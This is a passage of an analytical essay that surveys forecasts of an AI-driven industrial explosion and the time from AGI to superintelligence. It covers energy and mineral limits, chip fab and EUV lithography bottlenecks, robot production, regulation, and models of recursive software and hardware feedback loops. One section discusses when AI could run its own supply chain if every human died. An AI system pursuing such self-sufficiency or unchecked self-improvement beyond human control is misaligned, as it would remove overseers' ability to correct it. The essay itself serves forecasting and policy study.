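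Oil would run short much sooner. People have extracted about half of all recoverable oil and burned most of what they extracted. They have extracted roughly an eighth of the copper, and nearly all of that is still in use. About 1,500 billion barrels of oil remain. Doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and a fivefold increase would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. Natural gas could support growth to about eight or ten times the present economy, and coal could support more, but burning them on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

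An economy that switched to electricity would grow more slowly, because solar and nuclear plants need more equipment for the same energy. At the costs projected for 2030, the growth rate would be 0.50 with nuclear power (doubling in 1.4 years) and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage (doubling in 1.5 years). At 2023 costs, the solar economy would take 1.9 years to double. These solar figures are optimistic, since Binder agreed with a reader that four hours of storage is too little.

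The table above therefore understates how much giving up fossil fuels would slow growth. It accounts for both poorer ores and a new energy system by doubling the equipment that mining and drilling need, which lowers the growth rate only to 0.70. A solar economy would take a year and a half to double even without construction delays, so a doubling time of 1.2 years is too short for it unless energy technology improves.

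Solar power might repay the energy used to make it much faster than today's panels do, which take about a year. Binder later worked out a system designed to last one year instead of twenty-five, with very thin panels and as little material as possible. Including storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, it would repay its energy in about ten days. Allowing for the factories and for delays, the power supply could double in ten days to a month. The design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, so it is more relevant to the later stages of an industrial explosion than to the start.

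### Consumption and the slow start

The largest drop in the table comes from consumption. Binder uses a standard economic model in which the best growth rate for people who care about both present and future consumption is (g − ρ)/η. Here g is the maximum growth rate, ρ measures impatience, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Estimates of η range from about 1 to 2, so patient people would reinvest between half and nearly all of output.

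The 2.2-year doubling time corresponds to reinvesting a little more than half of output. It is longer than the 20 months given earlier for an economy that consumes half its output because it also includes delays and resource costs. At today's rate of reinvestment, doubling would take about six years. Binder expects competition to push reinvestment higher. If two countries start equal and could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, one that does so will produce twice as much after two years as one that reinvests half.

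Today's economy couldn't grow at these rates straight away because it makes plenty of consumer goods but few robots and too few of the machine tools needed to build them. Binder modelled the transition with 71 industries and found that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. He treats electricity as the best single measure of the economy's size because everything else needs it. Electricity generation grows slowly at first because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment, whereas machinery and metals could double within months.

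Construction delays account for much of the four years. Without them, the first doubling of electricity would take about 2.4 years if factories ran around the clock. Converting existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most, because people are using most of them and much of the rest is housing. Reinvesting more than about 70 per cent of output wouldn't help much either, because growth then depends on how fast the industries that make machinery and buildings can expand.

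The start could be easier than this if companies have already built many robots and factories when AGI arrives. It could also be slower, because investors may hesitate and early construction would still depend on human methods. Either way, the number of robots would probably double several times before the power supply doubled once. The yearly doublings in the previous section are therefore a reasonable guide to early robot growth, but industry as a whole would take several years to reach that pace.

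### Chip factories

Forethought gives no doubling time for fabs. C. C. Wei, the chief executive of TSMC, told investors that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full output, according to Culpium's *TSMC to Musk*. Older fabs took a little less time on average. TrendForce cites a study of 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. These fabs took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to production (654 in Taiwan and 736 in the United States).

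New fabs also need machines that very few companies can make. ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. It shipped 48 in 2025, according to the blog post *ASML Plans 60 Plus EUV Systems in 2026 as Memory Expansion Accelerates* (2026). In July 2026 ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines at about 65 for the year, planned 30 per cent more for 2027, and was considering another 30 per cent for 2028. By October its chief executive expected shortages in both years even with these increases, and was looking for ways to expand further in 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

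At 30 per cent growth a year, production of EUV machines doubles about every 2.6 years. The shortage already affects the largest customer, TSMC. Lapedus, in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*, cites an analyst's estimate that TSMC will get 38 of ASML's 88 machines in 2027, although it wants about 45.

The yearly doubling of NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips suggests that the AI chip industry has grown faster than this. Higher prices and better designs can explain part of the difference, and chipmakers can shift production from phones and laptops to AI. ASML sells upgrades that let existing machines process more silicon, and TSMC is converting older production lines to its more advanced 3-nanometre process, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. But a production line can only switch to AI once, so lasting growth in the number of chips requires new fabs and machines.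 TechSoda expects supply to stay tight for three years.

A reader commented under Binder's first article that doubling the production of advanced chips might be the main bottleneck in an industrial explosion, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not at the first. The reader thought this depended on whether spending much more money could make up for long lead times in such a complex industry. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that industry can compensate for long lead times by building more at once.

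Chip-making capacity can double in less time than it takes to build a fab, but only if each wave of new fabs is large enough. If a wave takes three years and quadruples capacity, for example, capacity doubles every 1.5 years on average. Doubling every year would require each three-year wave to multiply capacity by eight. If fabs took five years to reach full output, the longest time Wei gives, each wave would have to multiply it by 32.

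But a larger wave needs more of every input at once. For repeated waves to quadruple capacity every three years, the supply of EUV machines would have to grow by nearly 60 per cent a year, about twice ASML's planned rate. AI and robots might make that possible, but neither Binder nor the reader showed how. Binder said he hadn't investigated chips in detail, and that his model might obscure the problem by counting chips as part of a larger industry. He later wrote that chips and robots, with their long supply chains, could plausibly limit growth more than energy does.

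Another comment in the discussion suggested that older chips, which don't need EUV machines, would be much easier to mass-produce. These might be good enough for many robots, but they would help less with the chip production loop, which aims to increase AI's total computing power. Binder's point that chips are a small share of equipment also applies only to industry in general. Robots and power stations could multiply quickly while AI's computing power grew at the slower pace of advanced fabs.

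### Knowledge that nobody has written down

New fabs also need people, or AI systems, that know how to run them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could maintain and expand its own supply chain, from mines to fabs, if every human died. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks it more likely than not that AI could do this within 10 years. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

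Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of specialists know things about particular machines that no textbook contains. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable AI could also learn unfamiliar jobs by trial and error. The chip shortage strengthens her point about profit. Lee doubts that replacing workers would make a fab run much faster, since most of its routine tasks are probably automated already.

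They also disagree about robot bodies. Cotra thinks robots are held back mainly by the AI that controls them. Lee thinks their hands are still far worse than human hands, and that durability matters even more, because a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week isn't worth buying. His example is Starship, a company whose delivery robots already worked well when he saw them six years earlier but still aren't everywhere. He expects getting from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots to take 10 to 20 years. Denain and Rivière's plausible range implies faster growth. If output reached 5 to 10 million robots a year by the end of 2030 and then doubled every year, the total would pass 100 million six or seven years after the jump in demand. That calculation assumes the robots last, which Lee disputes.

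An industrial explosion could happen even if some work still required people. Lee expects machines to take over 95 to 99 per cent of a typical job while a person does the rest. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because automation would free people from the other 19. If they had to do one task in a hundred, it could grow a hundredfold. Lee's expectation is therefore compatible with many years of rapid growth. The difficulty is getting people with the right skills to the right places. A mine in Chile needs someone on site, and an office worker can't quickly replace a specialist in a chip factory.

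### Regulation and competition

Governments could also slow the build-out or forbid it. Slow approval already delays chip factories. A fab takes about 19 months to build in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, according to figures from the construction company Exyte cited in Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. Permits take longer there, and crews don't work around the clock. In Binder's model, delays of this size slow growth without stopping it. Doubling the average delay for buildings from one year to two lowers the growth rate from 0.60 to 0.49, which adds about three months to the doubling time.

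A ban would matter much more, but Binder thinks one would be hard to maintain. If one American state prohibited automated factories, a neighbouring state could host them and collect the profits. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. If production doubled every year, a two-year lead would mean four times the production. Even an agreement between the two countries would fail unless they could stop every other country from obtaining the robots and the AI. Binder also argues in an interview with Moorhouse that competition makes restraint unstable.

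This argument is more convincing for robots than for advanced chips. Many countries can make motors and gearboxes, but every leading fab depends on machines from one Dutch company, so a few governments could restrict new fabs if they agreed to. Competition also gives countries a reason to build, but they may not manage to do so quickly. Vasco Grilo's objection about likelihood therefore applies to politics as much as to technology. Binder's models calculate how fast an automated economy could grow if its owners wanted it to, but don't estimate the chance that governments would let them.

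## How long would it take to get from AGI to superintelligence?

The time from AGI to superintelligence depends mostly on which feedback loop takes AI past human level. If better software is enough, it could take less than a year. If AI also needs far more chips, it could take five to ten years or longer. Forethought gives no single duration. Davidson and colleagues describe three scenarios they find fairly plausible, but don't say how likely each one is.

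In the gradual scenario, the software and chip technology loops are too weak to make progress accelerate without the chip production loop, so an explosion requires all three. It starts at about the pace of AI progress between 2020 and 2024, because new fabs take years to build, and speeds up until doublings take months or less. In the bumpy scenario, software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows down, and the hardware loops take over slowly. In the rapid scenario, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months. AI then becomes good enough at engineering to make chips and build fabs with shorter delays, so the hardware loops start fast, before the software loop has noticeably slowed.

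By Forethought's rule of thumb, AI in the bumpy scenario makes one jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 before it has to wait for more hardware, and in the rapid scenario it makes at least two. Davidson and colleagues think strategists have neglected the gradual and bumpy scenarios, in which AI becomes significantly superhuman only after long delays and industrial expansion.

### If software is enough

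Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after an AI company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company then has 900 times as much thinking but no additional computing power. Each run of the simulation draws four numbers at random from these ranges:

| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
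| r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room before software reaches its limits, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Number of times the pace doubles when the number of parallel researchers doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last row reflects duplicated work and the need for experiments. At the median, doubling the number of researchers working in parallel raises the pace by only about 23 per cent.

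Davidson and Houlden estimated the initial speed-up using a survey of five AI researchers and a simple economic model. The researchers' estimates for AI progress as a whole ranged from 2 to 20 times and averaged 5, which implies a tenfold speed-up of software if software accounts for half of progress. The model gave a 15-fold speed-up. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easier improvements. Software had recently doubled about every three months by their measure, so an eightfold speed-up makes the next doubling take 11 days. Later doublings take more or less time depending on r, which falls to zero as software reaches its limits.

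The simulation gives a 57 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress happen in one year, and a 41 per cent chance that they happen in four months. For more than ten years of progress, the chances are 18 per cent in one year and 12 per cent in four months. A year of progress means the combined gains from software and hardware in a year at the recent pace, which is about a tenfold increase in effective compute.

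The one-year results depend mainly on the initial speed-up. If the pace stayed constant after that, a sixfold speed-up of software would fit three years of progress into one, and a twentyfold speed-up would fit ten. By our calculation, the range in the table gives speed-ups at least this large chances of 60 and 17 per cent, almost the same as the full simulation. Doubts about r therefore weaken the one-year forecast less than doubts about the initial speed-up, for which the evidence is a handful of opinions and a simple model. Acceleration matters more over shorter periods. At a constant pace, the chance of three years of progress in four months would be 21 per cent instead of 41.

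### The need for experiments

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and 900 times as much thinking would have to share the same chips. Davidson and Houlden allow for this by giving thinking and computing power equal weight, which is one reason why 900 times the thinking yields only about a 15-fold speed-up in the economic model. They also argue that the most important experiments are about as large as the training run of a leading model. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so software has kept improving even though companies have never been able to run many more of these experiments. AI researchers interviewed for the forecasting project AI 2027 thought that having only a tenth of the computing power would slow them down by just 40 per cent.

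That last figure is an opinion about a tenfold cut, and the scenario involves a far larger cut per unit of thinking. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed, because nobody knows whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, though researchers can already predict some results from very small ones. They calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if no such bottleneck appeared and r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9.

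### How much AI research is automated now?

AI companies haven't yet reached the starting point of these models. AI's share of the approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues. But writing code is only part of research. The 26 per cent figure for August 2026 comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers research and development more broadly. That estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. They tentatively project that by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete research projects that last months.

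The best outside evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to AP (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret much of it. Extra chips and staff may also explain part of the increase. But if the pace of progress can double while people lead most of the research, a threefold speed-up after full automation seems quite possible.

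Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, provides evidence on what software can do without larger training runs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 calculations. If software supplies three quarters of progress instead of half, an eightfold speed-up of software produces six years' worth of progress in one year, rather than four years' worth.

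But the same fact may leave software less room to improve. Davidson and Houlden assumed that a company would need 10^28 calculations to train AI that can automate AI research, 10,000 times as many as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. If 10^26 is enough, the gap is only a factor of 100. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports the objection about experiments.

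### More efficient or more intelligent?

Effective compute is an imperfect measure of the distance to superintelligence, because more efficient AI isn't necessarily more intelligent. Ord points out that many models of an intelligence explosion describe a "labour explosion", in which the same chips run more and more copies of an AI that is no cleverer than before. He treats these models as a rough lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But he doubts that even unlimited effective compute would produce AI that excels at everything. Much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and performance may level off where no such check exists. AI could then be far better than people at mathematics and programming without being superintelligent.

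*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research group GovAI, points out that in the usual models, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and treats efficiency and capability separately. Progress then keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do hold up all the others. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to be spread over more tasks.

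Tadepalli estimates separate versions of r for capability and efficiency. For capability, r is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. He bases this on the length of the tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. That length has doubled every four to seven months. For efficiency, r is 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. Software progress keeps accelerating in 49 per cent of his simulations, close to Forethought's original estimate of 50 per cent. It does so in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, so 49 per cent may be too high.

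### How long does each trip round a loop take?

Ord distinguishes the generation time of a loop from its doubling time. A loop that doubles AI's ability in one second has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples it in two seconds, but its generation time is half as long. If T is the generation time, the doubling time is

D = T / log₂(improvement per trip)

Suppose each trip takes three months, and AI improves by a factor of 2 on the first trip, 4 on the next, then 16, then 256. The doubling time falls from three months to 11 days, and AI improves about 33,000-fold in a year. Even if the gains kept growing like this, the total improvement by any date would be finite, because AI makes only four trips a year and each one brings a finite gain.

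For growth to reach infinity, infinitely many trips around the feedback loop must fit into a finite time. Trips of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to two years, but the total for trips of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit, even though they also keep getting shorter. Ord thinks each loop probably has a minimum time per trip. He suggests that growth might accelerate while AI shortens the trips, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once they can't get any shorter, and then level off.

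In the software loop, AI can take just seconds to redesign the program that gives a model its tools and instructions, but Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly unless the model itself improves. To increase effective compute by six orders of magnitude in a year with four training runs, each run would have to raise it about 32-fold, compared with about 1.8-fold per quarter at the recent pace. Fine-tuning between runs would help.

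The hardware feedback loops can take far longer to complete. Ord thinks developing a successor to EUV lithography could take decades. If each wave of new fabs takes three years, increasing chip production a thousandfold in six years would require each of the two waves to multiply it by about 32.

AI could use some of its software gains to shorten training runs. When Davidson and Houlden added this to their model, the results barely changed, but they assumed that runs could keep getting shorter as progress accelerated. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) supports Ord's view that the length of the development cycle becomes a limit when research is very productive. It also shows that AI research as a whole could accelerate when organisations share improvements, even if no single organisation's self-improvement loop is strong enough to accelerate on its own.

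### When the loops work together

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several research sectors that improve one another. Ord gives the simplest version, with one sector and no experiments. If A is the efficiency of AI and L is the amount of research labour, then progress per year is

Ȧ = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher, while λ (for parallel work) and β (for improvements becoming harder to find) have the same meaning as in Davidson and Houlden's formula for r. Once AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips C, the amount of labour is C × A, because AI that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers on the same chips. The equation becomes

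Ȧ = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate rises over time if λ is greater than β. When research needs no computing power for experiments, this is the same as r being above 1.

Each sector also gains from progress in the others. Better software speeds up chip research, and better chips run more AI researchers. A larger economy can also pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of tasks elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years. Tasks that AI can't yet do don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough.

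We can infer little about when superintelligence would arrive from the six-year figure, which isn't a literal forecast. If a growth curve reaches infinity after six years, a millionfold improvement could come after about three years, if growth accelerates as gently as Davidson and Houlden's median values imply, or in the last three minutes, if the growth rate doubles every time AI doubles in efficiency. The simulation does show that a little automation outside software could matter a great deal, which makes a long wait for hardware less likely.

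### A worked example

In the following example, which is our own, we place superintelligence six orders of magnitude of effective compute beyond AGI. No source sets this threshold, but Davidson and Houlden illustrate what such a gain might mean, based on an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A company that starts with 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts could end up with 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking four times as fast. Each would surpass the best human expert by about three times as much as that expert surpasses a typical one.

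| Route | Time for six orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year | 6 years |
| Software supplies everything in a rapid explosion | Under 1 year |
| Software stops at three; the number of chips doubles once a year | 10 years, plus the software phase |
| Software stops at three; the number of chips follows the accelerating robot schedule | About 5.4 years, plus the software phase |

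Davidson and Houlden's results imply a chance of between 18 and 57 per cent for the under-one-year route, which needs six years of progress in one year. In the last two rows, the remaining three orders of magnitude require about ten doublings of the chip stock. Ten years is longer than the six years at the recent pace because the example assumes that software stops improving. That is probably too pessimistic, since more hardware lets researchers discover algorithms that work only at larger scales. If software again supplied half the progress, five doublings of chips would be enough.

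Better chips would also shorten the wait. If their quality doubled every two years while their number doubled every year, the wait would fall from ten years to just under seven. AI research could speed up chip design further, though today's kind of chip can improve by only about two orders of magnitude.

The slow start of an industrial explosion would lengthen the faster hardware route. A thousand times as many chips would need about ten times today's electricity supply, even if AI's share of it rose a hundredfold. If power generation took four years to double, two more to double again and one year for each doubling after that, it would take a little over seven years to grow tenfold. That would delay the 5.4-year route but not the ten-year one. More efficient chips would reduce the delay.

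Fabs are a tighter limit. ASML plans 30 per cent annual growth for its EUV machines, and at that rate a thousandfold increase would take 26 years. Both hardware routes therefore depend on AI and robots expanding the chip supply chain much faster than its owners now intend.

The time from AGI to superintelligence also depends on when each explosion starts. AI may automate AI research before it can do all other cognitive work. Part of the software explosion would then happen before AGI, leaving less progress to make afterwards. The hardware routes start only when robots can build fabs, which may be years after AGI, and that wait would add to the total time.
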